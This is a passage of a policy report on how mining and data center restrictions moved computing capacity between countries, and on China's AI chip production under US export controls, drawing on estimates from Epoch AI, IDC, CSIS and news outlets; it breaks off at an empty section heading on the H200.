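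Cambridge has not updated the map since January 2022. In 2024, it instead surveyed 49 mining companies and found that 75.4% of their activity was in the United States. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) warns that American companies were more likely to take part and that the survey collected no data from China. The survey still gives a lower limit for the American share, though a rough one because Cambridge weighted the answers by electricity use. The companies that answered had 48% of the global hashrate, and 75.4% of 48% is 36%. The United States would therefore have had about 36% even if every other miner had been somewhere else, which is close to Luxor's estimate.

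### Where the machines stayed

Kazakhstan soon lost most of the mining it had gained. Its grid ran short of electricity in late 2021, and the government began rationing power to miners. Didar Bekbauov's company, which hosted machines for other miners, had a site that went without power half of the time, then 80% of the time, and then all of the time (BNN Bloomberg, 2021). Bekbauov closed a 10-megawatt facility, and some investors shipped their machines on to Russia and the United States. After the government cut miners off from the grid, almost all of the international miners left, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Kazakhstan's capacity was 15 EH/s in June 2026, down from 27 at its peak, while global capacity had grown several times over.

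The United States has kept nearly the same share of mining since January 2022, and its capacity has grown almost fivefold. This doesn't yet show that American mining would outlast China's ban, which is still in force. If China lifted the ban, some miners might return for cheap power. But the contrast with Kazakhstan does show that a country needs reliable electricity to keep computing that arrives suddenly.

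The American sites may also stay in use after mining there ends. Philpot reports that publicly traded mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing. They keep the land and power connections and replace the mining machines with AI chips. Some sites that grew because of China's ban may be turning into American AI data centers, although Philpot's figures don't show how many of them first took in machines moved from China.

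AI operators would probably relocate more slowly than miners did. Mining machines can shut down instantly when power is short, while AI data centers generally need a steady supply. Cambridge's 2025 report also notes that high-performance computing, which includes AI, earns much more from each unit of electricity but costs far more to set up. An AI company therefore has more reason to choose its location carefully and would lose more by leaving.

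### Singapore's moratorium and the growth of Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because they used so much electricity and water. It had been adding about 150 megawatts (MW) of capacity a year, according to iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand*. The government lifted the moratorium in 2022 but kept tight limits. *Market Spotlight SIJORI* (2025), by the data center tracking company DC Byte, reports that four applicants won a combined 80 MW and that the government later promised at least 300 MW more.

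Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, attracted many of the companies that could not build there. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's *Rise of Johor as Data Centre Hub* (2024) lists Johor's advantages as nearness to Singapore, plentiful land, cheaper power and good cable connections. In January 2025, DC Byte (2025) counted nearly 400 MW of working capacity in Johor and 1,072 MW in Singapore. Johor was already ahead of Singapore if the count included projects under construction or in planning. By mid-2025, that wider total had reached 5.8 gigawatts (GW), nearly double the figure a year earlier, according to the property consultancy Knight Frank in The Star's *Low data centre vacancy in Johor even as capacity doubles* (2025).

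The 5.8 GW figure overstates the moratorium's effect because most of those data centers did not exist yet. Singapore's earlier growth is a better guide to how much capacity it turned away. At 150 MW a year, it would have added about 450 MW during the three years of the moratorium and another 450 MW by 2025. The government offered about 380 MW after the moratorium, so the limits kept out roughly 500 to 900 MW, depending on how much of the permitted capacity had opened. That is enough to account for all of Johor's working capacity in January 2025 but only a small part of its planned capacity. The true figure could be higher because demand for AI grew quickly after 2022, or lower because Singapore might have run short of land and power anyway.

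The timing also points to other causes. Malaysia's data center boom gained strength at the end of 2022, according to EdgeProp's *New data centre demand has not stopped*. That was three years after Singapore's moratorium began and the same year it ended. Some delay is normal because projects take time to plan and build. But late 2022 was also when the United States restricted AI chip sales to China and when ChatGPT set off a rush to build AI data centers.

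Many Chinese companies came to Johor to rent the advanced chips they could not import. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, leases about 90% of the state's computing capacity, according to industry and government sources in The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Industry estimates in The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* put the Chinese market's share of Malaysia's 1.4 GW at about half. The two estimates are roughly consistent, since Johor has about 60% of the country's data centers and 90% of 60% is 54%.

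Not all Chinese demand came from US chip controls. A source familiar with DayOne, a large Singapore-based operator, said TikTok uses DayOne's sites to run its app on ordinary processors, not for AI. ByteDance would have needed space for those processors even if it could have bought every Nvidia chip it wanted. It might have put them in Singapore if Singapore had allowed it. Social media platforms took 61% of the 260 MW leased in Johor in the first half of 2025, according to Business Today's *Johor emerges as Southeast Asia’s fastest growing data centre hub* (2025), but the figure doesn't separate AI from other uses.

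Singapore's limits probably made Johor a data center location, and Chinese customers and the AI boom then made it a much larger one. Johor kept growing after the moratorium ended, as cluster theory would predict once builders, power lines and customers had gathered there. However, Singapore never returned to its earlier rules. EdgeProp puts Singapore's quota for new applications at 60 MW a year, less than half its former annual growth. Companies may still choose Johor because Singapore has little room for them, so the case does not show what would happen if Singapore opened fully again.

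### Dublin and Amsterdam

Ireland's grid operator in effect stopped accepting new data center connections around Dublin in late 2021 because it doubted that the local grid could supply them. In December 2025, the energy regulator replaced the freeze with rules that require new data centers to provide enough generation or storage to match their own demand. Irish data centers kept growing during the freeze because companies with earlier contracts could still build and expand. Data centers used 14% of the country's metered electricity in 2021 and 22% in 2024, according to official statistics. A freeze on new approvals can therefore take years to reduce construction, and a short one may end before it has much effect.

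Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer stopped approving data centers in July 2019. They ended the freeze a year later but capped further growth. In 2022, the Dutch government stopped new permits for very large data centers in most of the country while it wrote stricter national rules. Each new limit gave developers more reason to expect another one, even when the current freeze was short. Like the chipmaker in the earlier example, a company deciding whether to wait to build in Amsterdam would base its decision on how long it expected the limits to last.

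These projects are harder to trace than Singapore's. A company that can't build in Dublin or Amsterdam can choose among many cities in the European Union's single market, and may already have planned sites in several of them. Sunnucks, in *Data center diaspora*, cites a forecast by the consulting firm Kearney that European demand will shift toward Hungary, Greece, Portugal and Scandinavia. Kearney expects demand to slow in Germany, France and Britain, where power is short and political opposition is growing. The forecast covers the whole continent, so it is weak evidence about the effects of the two freezes.

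Power shortages also make it harder to isolate the effect of a freeze. If Dublin's grid could not have supplied more data centers, some of the projects would have gone elsewhere or failed even without a formal freeze, and blaming the freeze for those losses would overstate its effect. Singapore also faced limits on land and energy, but its capacity had been growing steadily until the government stopped it.

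### The US rule on renting chips abroad

A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, could deprive many data centers in Johor of their main customers. It requires a license to supply advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the site provides a large amount of computing to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

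The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance. To calculate a chip's score, regulators multiply the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 scores just under 16,000, so it takes about 750 of them to reach the threshold. Leading AI companies train their models on tens of thousands of chips or more. According to the National Law Review, the threshold applies to linked data centers together, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work among them.

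Data centers that already provided this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, or until about February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one could "face future export restrictions", according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. This is a serious threat, because a site that can't buy new American chips would soon fall behind, even if it kept its existing ones.

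Under an exception to the rule, operators can apply for permission to provide computing that a customer uses only for a qualifying commercial recommender system, software that chooses which videos or products to show people. ByteDance might therefore be able to keep running TikTok's recommendations in Johor while losing access to chips for training AI models.

The same rule requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the US government believes buyers there are more likely to pass them on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report each transaction. American cloud companies can therefore keep building in Malaysia, while a Malaysian or Singaporean competitor must apply for a license even if it has no Chinese customers.

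### Can Johor replace its Chinese customers?

Investors reacted before the government knew how many sites the rule would affect. Bankers told The Straits Times that lenders had stopped work on about half of the financing deals for upcoming data centers in Malaysia, and that they expected delays of up to six months. DayOne and Firmus Grid, an Australian company, postponed plans to sell shares to the public. AirTrunk, which has more than 420 MW of capacity in Malaysia, put off raising $1.5 billion. Part of the alarm comes from a separate case, not just the new rule. On November 24, the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China, along with six related entities.

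A former manager of a Malaysian project said that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". Lee Ting Han, the Johor official responsible for investment, expected some delays but no widespread cancellations. Neither had complete information. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the Malaysian government does not yet know how many Chinese customers the country's data centers have, because operators did not previously have to disclose them.

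Johor's future now depends partly on whether American customers take the space that Chinese customers give up. Analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expect demand to shift toward American companies. They add in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) that cloud companies facing restrictions in the United States could move projects to Malaysia. American companies were already the largest foreign investors in Malaysia in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit of approved investment, while Chinese investment was about 38 billion.

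Projects that have not yet opened are the most exposed. A developer who has built nothing can cancel or wait, while one with a finished building has already paid for it and has good reason to find another tenant. Malaysia has approved 117 data centers, but only 55 are operating. Power companies have secured electricity for 12.3 GW of planned capacity, almost nine times the estimated 1.4 GW now in use. Malaysia's government has said it will make data centers pay for the electricity they reserve even if they don't use it, which would discourage developers from reserving power for customers who may never come.

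If American companies fill Johor's data centers, Malaysia would keep most of its new capacity even after losing the customers who paid for many of the buildings and power connections. Chinese companies, however, would lose computing power they had rented abroad. If lenders stay away and the space remains empty, Johor could instead follow Kazakhstan. Johor's position looks stronger because its data centers still have power and many possible tenants, while Kazakhstan's miners lost their electricity.

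### American freezes in 2026

New York's one-year pause on large data centers made it the first state with a statewide moratorium. Maine's House of Representatives had passed a longer one in April, but it did not become law. By August, 127 other American jurisdictions had similar limits, according to *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026). Korolov also cites Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition and counted at least 75 projects that opponents or officials blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026. These projects were worth about $130 billion, roughly the total for all of 2025.

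Voters approved further limits in the November elections, including local moratoriums, and many successful Democratic candidates had campaigned for a halt to new AI data centers. Sunnucks reports that Democrats will take power in January in several states, including Texas, Ohio, Georgia and Iowa. Texas matters especially because it is one of the main places to build data centers in the United States. Goldman Sachs estimates that moratoriums could delay up to 45% of the country's planned data centers.

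Counting every planned project as a loss would greatly exaggerate how much computing the freezes could push abroad. Stanislav Kazanov, a technology consultant whom Sunnucks interviewed, said that 26% of the 633 GW of planned AI data center capacity is in states whose newly elected governors intend to stop new projects immediately. But 633 GW is about half of US generating capacity. Developers often propose several sites for every one they build, so many of these projects would have failed even without a moratorium.

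Kazanov expects companies blocked in one state to look for more welcoming states, federal land or sites with their own power before they leave the country. Computing that answers American users' requests is better located nearby because distance adds delay. Distance matters less for training a model, so Kazanov thinks training is more likely to move abroad, possibly to Malaysia, India, Canada or Mexico.

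The clearest sign so far of computing moving abroad is Alphabet's plan to invest $15 billion in data centers in Malaysia, announced the day after the election. Alphabet could hardly have arranged a project of that size overnight, so the vote itself can't have caused it. The company may have been responding to earlier opposition at home or to growing demand in Asia. Anthropic also told investors that it was looking at sites around the world to reduce its dependence on any one country, but it could have reasons for that besides American moratoriums.

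Sites abroad carry their own risks. *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) recounts that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. The Gulf states had attracted American companies with cheap energy, money and light regulation, and the attacks made them less appealing just as opposition to data centers was growing in the United States. A freeze sends projects abroad only if companies consider the foreign site safer or quicker than waiting or moving to another state.

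The American freezes are too recent to show any lasting effect. New York's began less than five months ago, and many of the candidates who promised more freezes have not yet taken office. At the usual pace of construction, even a foreign site approved in July would not open until 2028.

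## China's AI chip production under export controls

China is the largest economy to face limits on AI compute, and its government has spent heavily to get around them. Its chipmakers have grown fast since 2022 but still can't meet domestic demand. The controls contributed to both results, because US limits on AI chip exports increased demand for Chinese chips, while limits on chipmaking tools made it harder to produce them.

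### Limits on tools and limits on chips

The US tried to limit China's access to chipmaking tools before it broadly restricted AI chips. In 2018, according to AI Frontiers, US officials began urging the Dutch government to block sales to SMIC of ASML's EUV machines, which cost over $100 million each. Most Chinese companies could still buy the best AI chips until October 2022, when Washington restricted sales of those chips and a wider range of tools. The table shows how each step probably affected Chinese companies that design or make AI chips.

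| Date | Change | Likely effect on Chinese AI chipmakers |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | The Dutch government, under US pressure, blocks SMIC's first EUV machine | Less supply |
| 2019 | The United States restricts sales to Huawei | Huawei looks for Chinese suppliers |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts advanced AI chips | More customers |
| October 2022 onward | The United States, then Japan and the Netherlands, restrict more chipmaking tools | Less supply |
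| December 2024 | The United States bans sales of HBM to China | Less supply of AI chips, but more customers for Chinese memory |
| 2025 | The United States requires licenses for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market | More customers |
| January 2026 | The United States eases its review of H200 sales, but Beijing discourages purchases | Little change so far |
| November 2026 | The United States limits Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers and foreign chip factories | More customers, and more competition for SMIC's capacity |

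ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains that until the November rule, chip factories and packaging companies abroad could certify for themselves that an advanced chip for a Chinese designer needed no license. TSMC and Samsung have now paused shipments to ByteDance and Baidu, which gives the two Chinese companies more reason to turn to SMIC.

The controls on tools also have a large gap. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers still acquire the better deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and use them to make Huawei's AI chips. DUV machines, the generation before EUV, print coarser patterns, but a chipmaker can get finer ones by exposing the same layer several times, a method called multipatterning. Every extra exposure takes time and adds chances for error, so the chips cost more and fewer of them work.

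### What Chinese companies built

Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, shipped about 507,000 of its Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, according to SemiAnalysis estimates in The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Epoch AI expects about 1.5 million in 2026, roughly three times the 2024 figure.

Much of that growth relied on foreign parts. Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from TSMC. Chinese companies also collected about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the American ban took effect. Epoch AI expects the stockpiled HBM to run out in 2026. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips that year, it estimates that about 750,000 use a slower kind of memory that Chinese companies can supply and 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM. Only 240,000, or 16%, use the Chinese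 HBM that Huawei will need once the foreign supply is gone.

Moving production from TSMC to SMIC seems to have changed the design of the chips. The Ascend 910C of 2025 had two dies of about 665 square millimeters each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies because a large die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, the share of dies that work is

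*yield* = e^(−*D* × *S*)

where *D* is the number of defects per square millimeter and *S* is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimeter phone chip with an assumed yield of 70%, which implies a *D* of about 0.0026. At that rate, 18% of the larger Ascend dies would work, compared with 35% of the smaller ones. Huawei gets more working silicon from each wafer but puts less of it into each chip. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* noted that, on Huawei's own roadmap, its next chip for 2026 would be less powerful than the best one it already had.

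Other Chinese designers are much smaller. In 2025, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head shipped 265,000 AI chips, and Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin shipped about 116,000 each, according to figures from the Chinese news site Guancha cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Some newer companies have very high growth rates because they started from almost nothing. Moore Threads' revenue rose by nearly 1,800% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, Global Times reports, but that brought it to only 1.55 billion yuan, or about $230 million. By comparison, Nvidia expected revenue of $91 billion for May to July, according to AP.

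SMIC makes the most advanced chips produced in China. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. SemiAnalysis took apart a Huawei phone chip made with SMIC's process and compared it with a chip made with N6, an older TSMC process. The chips had similar density, but SMIC's process needed more multipatterning and was less mature and more expensive than N6.

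Forecasts from 2025 put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. Huawei's AI chips may need only a small part of it. At the defect rate in the phone chip example, a standard wafer would provide about 50 working dies of 400 square millimeters, enough for 25 Ascend 950s. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would then take about 43,000 wafers, or 6% of a year's output, before any losses in packaging. But Huawei's phones and its rivals also need SMIC's advanced processes. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes that capacity as a more immediate constraint than China's ability to design chips.

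Memory is the tighter limit for Huawei. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has started producing HBM3, which South Korean companies began shipping in 2022. Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of CXMT's output is usable. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) gives a yield of 20 to 30% for the newer HBM3E, compared with about 70% at SK hynix. Epoch AI uses estimates that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

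CXMT can afford to expand. It earned a net profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier. CXMT sells mostly ordinary memory, and a worldwide shortage has pushed up the price. That shortage contributed more to the profit than export controls did. Even so, the profit makes CXMT's new capacity more likely to last, at least while memory prices stay high.

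Chinese makers of chipmaking tools have increased their share of the home market. According to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, their share was 10 to 15% before the controls, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. They had about 40% of the market for etching tools and for thin-film deposition tools. CSIS thinks most of these sales were for older processes. Scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly built an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine with help from former ASML engineers and parts from old ASML equipment, but Epoch AI doubts that Chinese-made advanced lithography will be ready before 2030.

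The state has paid for much of this. CSIS cites an estimate of $150 billion in public money since 2014, about three times what the US CHIPS Act of 2022 authorized. The newsletter AI Central reports that a third national chip fund, with $47.5 billion, followed in May 2024.

### How much of the Chinese market Nvidia lost

Estimates of Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market in 2026 range from zero to about a third, mostly because sources count different things.

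| Nvidia's share | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About 95% | Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive | The period before the controls |
| 66% in 2024, 40% in 2025, 8% in 2026 | Bernstein, an investment research firm | Estimates for the first two years and an early forecast for the third |
| 55% in 2025 | Guancha | 2.2 million of about 4 million chips |
| 34% in the first half of 2026 | IDC, a market research firm | 678,000 of 2.0 million chips |
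| "Zero" in May 2026 | Huang | Nvidia's official sales of new AI chips |

Huang and IDC could both be right. Nvidia reported no official shipments of new AI chips to Chinese customers in the first half of 2026, but smugglers can still bring its products into China, and sellers may have had older stock. Baptista and Pan (*Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*) note that IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted or whether they included smuggled, banned chips.

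Bernstein's estimates for 2025 were already lower than Guancha's, so the two probably define the market differently. Bernstein's forecast for 2026 also looks too low by IDC's count. IDC expects the Chinese market to grow by 19% in 2026, which would bring it to about 4.8 million chips if it was 4 million in 2025. The 678,000 Nvidia chips from the first half alone would be 14% of that.

TrendForce, another research firm, forecasts that Chinese suppliers will take nearly 90% of the country's high-end market in 2026, up from the roughly 50% it forecast in December 2025. It also expects shipments of 5 million high-end Chinese chips this year. IDC counted only 2 million AI chips of all kinds in the first half, including foreign ones, so TrendForce must be using a broader definition or expecting shipments to rise sharply in the second half. UBS, a bank, doesn't expect Chinese companies to come close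 to 90% of the market until 2028.

These sources all agree that Nvidia has lost a great deal of market share and that Huawei has gained the most. IDC puts Huawei's share at 28%, with 572,000 chips in six months, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

### From market share to computing power

Chinese chipmakers' share of their home market can rise even as the total supply of chips in China falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese chipmakers sell 40 of the 100 chips their country buys. A ban then removes almost all foreign chips, and Chinese chipmakers raise their sales to 54 in a market of 60. Their share rises from 40% to 90%, but their output grows by only 35%, and buyers in China get 40% fewer chips.

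China's AI chip market has nearly stopped growing in units. IDC's figures imply that shipments of graphics processors, the type Nvidia makes, fell by about 350,000 in the first half of 2026, while shipments of other AI chips, nearly all from Chinese companies, rose by about 450,000. Total shipments grew by roughly 5%. Total computing power may have grown more, because many of the lost Nvidia chips were weakened H20s.

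Comparing Huawei with Nvidia worldwide gives a better idea of what China can produce. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, summarize Epoch AI's estimate as a product of two gaps. Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Its best chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300. A quarter of a seventh is 1/28. The full estimate uses the actual mix of chips:

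880,000 H100-equivalents ÷ 23,000,000 H100-equivalents ≈ 3.8%, or about 1/26

Epoch AI rounds the gap to 25 times. Its uncertainty range puts Huawei at no more than 6% of Nvidia.

Other estimates are similar. CFR expected Huawei to make 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. IFP's estimate for 2026, in testimony published by the Hudson Institute, is 1 to 2%. It is lower partly because it compares Huawei with total US production rather than with Nvidia alone.

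These calculations use the chips' specifications, which probably overstate how well Huawei's chips perform. Huawei's software, CANN, is less mature than Nvidia's, so developers get less out of each chip. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei is closer to Nvidia in connecting chips. Its current system links 384 of them, and one due this year links 8,192, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. A large system makes up for weak chips by using more of them, so it doesn't increase the total supply of computing power.

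The Ascend 950 has about half the computing power of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, putting Huawei about four years behind. Epoch AI expects the gap to remain three to four years through 2030. Nvidia's B200 arrived in late 2024, and Huawei's first chip close to it should come in late 2028. In September, Huawei moved up the release of its next training chip by three quarters, to early 2027. Somala and Bye took the faster roadmap into account and still expect Huawei to remain about four years behind.

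Epoch AI compared the computing power Nvidia can produce with what Huawei could produce using only Chinese HBM. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so the total gap is almost 200 times. By 2028, Nvidia should have 11 times as much usable HBM and get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a gap of about 100 times. Chinese memory production is therefore catching up, while SMIC's older processes increasingly hold Huawei back.

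China's chip output can grow a great deal even if the delay stays constant. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, China increases the wafers it devotes to HBM 18-fold by the end of 2030, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That would be at least 13 times Huawei's 2026 output and between half and four-fifths of what Nvidia is making now. Nvidia would be far ahead by then, but Huawei's absolute output matters to a government worried about how much AI China could run without American chips.

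Huawei also plans to stack layers of computing silicon, a method it calls LogicFolding, to fit in more transistors without EUV. Epoch AI found that US export controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding two layers. The controls are thus steering research toward methods they don't restrict, as the cotton shortage steered British inventors toward Indian cotton. Huawei is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and expects to use the method in its AI chips in 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack denser silicon in 2028.

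The shortage of chips also limits China's data centers. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in the country. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the site has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes too few chips, and its best ones do less computing per unit of electricity.

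### Where China's compute comes from

Chinese companies fill much of the gap with American-designed chips. The Russian technology site ServerNews reports in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* that IFP puts China's total compute at 4.6 million H100-equivalents. About 23% of China's compute is in data centers abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia, according to *الصين تلجأ إلى استئجار رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للالتفاف على القيود الأمريكية* from the Syrian state news agency SANA. Smuggled chips provide about another fifth. Chinese-made chips should reach 1.7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, or 37% of the total. That leaves roughly a fifth for legally imported chips.

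All of these figures are uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the total at 2.8 million in April 2026, with a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but the number could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk, in its latest model, and IFP both estimate that China rents about a fifth of its compute. The rented chips are in large clusters, so they make up a larger share of the compute China can use to train its most advanced models, which ChinaTalk estimates at a third.

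Before the November rule, IFP expected China's total compute to reach 8.8 million in 2027, including 3 million from Chinese-made chips. It expected Chinese production to grow by three-quarters in a year, but its share of the country's compute to fall from 37% to 34% because rentals would grow faster, from 1 million to 2.8 million. If the rule only stops rentals from growing, and Chinese factories make as many chips as IFP expected, the total will be 7 million and the Chinese-made share will be 43%.

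The rule gives Chinese chipmakers more customers. Alibaba has said it will train more of its Qwen models on T-Head's chips. But chip factories can't increase production quickly. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin quotes a person familiar with the AI company Moonshot, who said its major releases could go from six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas compute. Analysts in the article expect Huawei's chips to fill part of the gap by 2027.

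### Would China have built more without the controls?

Huawei's small output doesn't prove that export controls held it back, because Nvidia leads every other chip company, including American ones that can use TSMC freely. Experts disagree about how much Huawei would have produced without the controls.

Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell argue in a CSIS study of localization that the controls mainly sped up China's move to its own chips and tools. For decades, Beijing pressed Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results because foreign chips were better. The controls made foreign supplies look unreliable, so they began to cooperate with the government's plans. In AI Frontiers, the historian Chris Miller instead stresses how large SMIC could have become with EUV machines. Companies such as Samsung and Intel would then have invested less, expecting SMIC to drive down their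 profits. CXMT would also have had better tools for making HBM.

Some of the evidence on each side is weak. CSIS notes that China's chip output fell by 9.8% in 2022 and that its capacity to make older chips grew four times faster than world demand between 2014 and 2025. But the controls began in October 2022, too late to explain much of that year's decline, and eight of those eleven years came before them. Miller relied on congressional testimony that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Later estimates are about four times as high, although many of those chips contained TSMC dies.

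China's earlier plans for self-reliance help show what it could have done without the controls. The government aimed for Chinese companies to supply 70% of the country's chips by 2025, but they reached about 30%. This supports CSIS's point that money alone did not win over customers. However, Chinese chipmaking was already advancing before the October 2022 controls. ICLE, an American law and economics center, quotes analyst Gregory Allen's finding that SMIC was selling 7-nanometer chips by July 2022 at the latest. Earlier measures against Huawei may have encouraged this progress.

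CSIS's strongest example of export controls helping Chinese industry is chipmaking tools. If Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market had grown steadily from zero in 2014 to 15% in 2021, the same pace would have brought it to about 24% in 2025. Their actual share was 35%, so the controls may have added 11 percentage points. Part of the difference could have come from growing experience or from the boom in factories for older chips, where Chinese tools are most competitive. Still, the timing suggests that chipmakers bought Chinese tools because they feared losing foreign ones. CSIS also says that many American toolmakers' sales to China are still rising, but more slowly than they would if Chinese factories weren't replacing American equipment.

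Miller's case gains support from chips that the controls restricted less. China expanded fastest where its companies could buy the tools they wanted.

| Kind of chip | Limits on tools | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Older processors and other basic chips | Few | About half of world capacity |
| Ordinary memory | No EUV, and limits on some other tools | CXMT has 9.5% of world revenue |
| AI processors | No EUV, and stricter limits on SMIC than on CXMT | Huawei makes less than 4% of Nvidia's compute |

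The table can't show how much of the difference the controls caused, because the figures measure different things and Washington put the strictest limits on the most difficult technology, where China would have been weakest anyway. It does show that Chinese companies can build very large chip industries without a foreign ban to bring them customers, as they did with solar panels and electric vehicles.

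Demand remains the weak point in Miller's argument. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will keep choosing Western chips for training when they can get them. But with EUV machines, SMIC could have made phone chips first and been ready to make AI chips in quantity whenever customers wanted them.

The two sides are partly judging different policies. CSIS's argument applies to the ban on chips, which gave Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia. Miller's applies to the limits on chipmaking tools, which kept SMIC from serving those customers. Banning only chips would probably do the most to build up a rival's industry, and restricting only tools would do the least. With both in force, the net effect, *A* − *N*, is probably positive for Chinese toolmakers and negative for the production of advanced chips. Huawei has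 a larger share of the Chinese AI chip market than it would have had without the controls, but its chips come from worse factories than it could have had.

Better software may be another lasting gain. The controls push Chinese developers to work with Huawei's chips, and Epoch AI points out that their complaints and fixes could improve Huawei's CANN software, much as American AI companies helped Nvidia improve its software. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese developers made more copies of open language model projects to work on around major US policy announcements, and that the increase was far larger than among American developers. It also found that Chinese research shifted toward methods that save compute. These changes coincided with the controls, but the study does not show that the controls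 caused them, because DeepSeek's success and new government support for open models came in the same years.

If SMIC had been able to buy EUV machines from ASML, China would have had less reason to develop its own. The controls may therefore have left China with many fewer advanced chips in the 2020s but started an effort that could give it independent lithography in the 2030s. ASML needed decades and a worldwide network of suppliers to build machines that print thousands of wafers a day, and a working laboratory machine is far from that. But if the Shenzhen project succeeds, China would have an industry that it probably would not have built otherwise, and later US or Dutch decisions could not take it away.

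## What happened when restrictions were lifted or eased

The US government has twice let Nvidia sell China a chip it had earlier barred, but Nvidia's sales there did not recover. Many Chinese companies tried to buy the chips, but their own government blocked most of the purchases. Nvidia's best chips stayed under the American ban throughout, so neither reversal restored the conditions of early 2022.

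### The H20 in 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to be weak enough to sell legally in China. It sold $12 billion to $15 billion worth there in 2024, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). In April 2025, the Commerce Department began requiring a license for each sale, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and supplies it no longer needed. In July, the department reversed itself and said it would grant the licenses.

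Few orders followed. Chinese officials told companies to avoid the H20, citing security concerns. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia left the chip out of its sales forecast in late August, although its finance chief, Colette Kress, thought sales could reach $5 billion in the coming quarter if geopolitical tensions eased. In September, China's internet regulator told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of them, according to NDTV Profit's *China Orders Firms To Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says*.

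By November, Nvidia had sold only about $50 million of H20s under the new licenses, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2025). That was less than 2% of sales in an average 2024 quarter, which were at least $3 billion. In Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025), Kress blamed geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition.

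### The H200 in 2026

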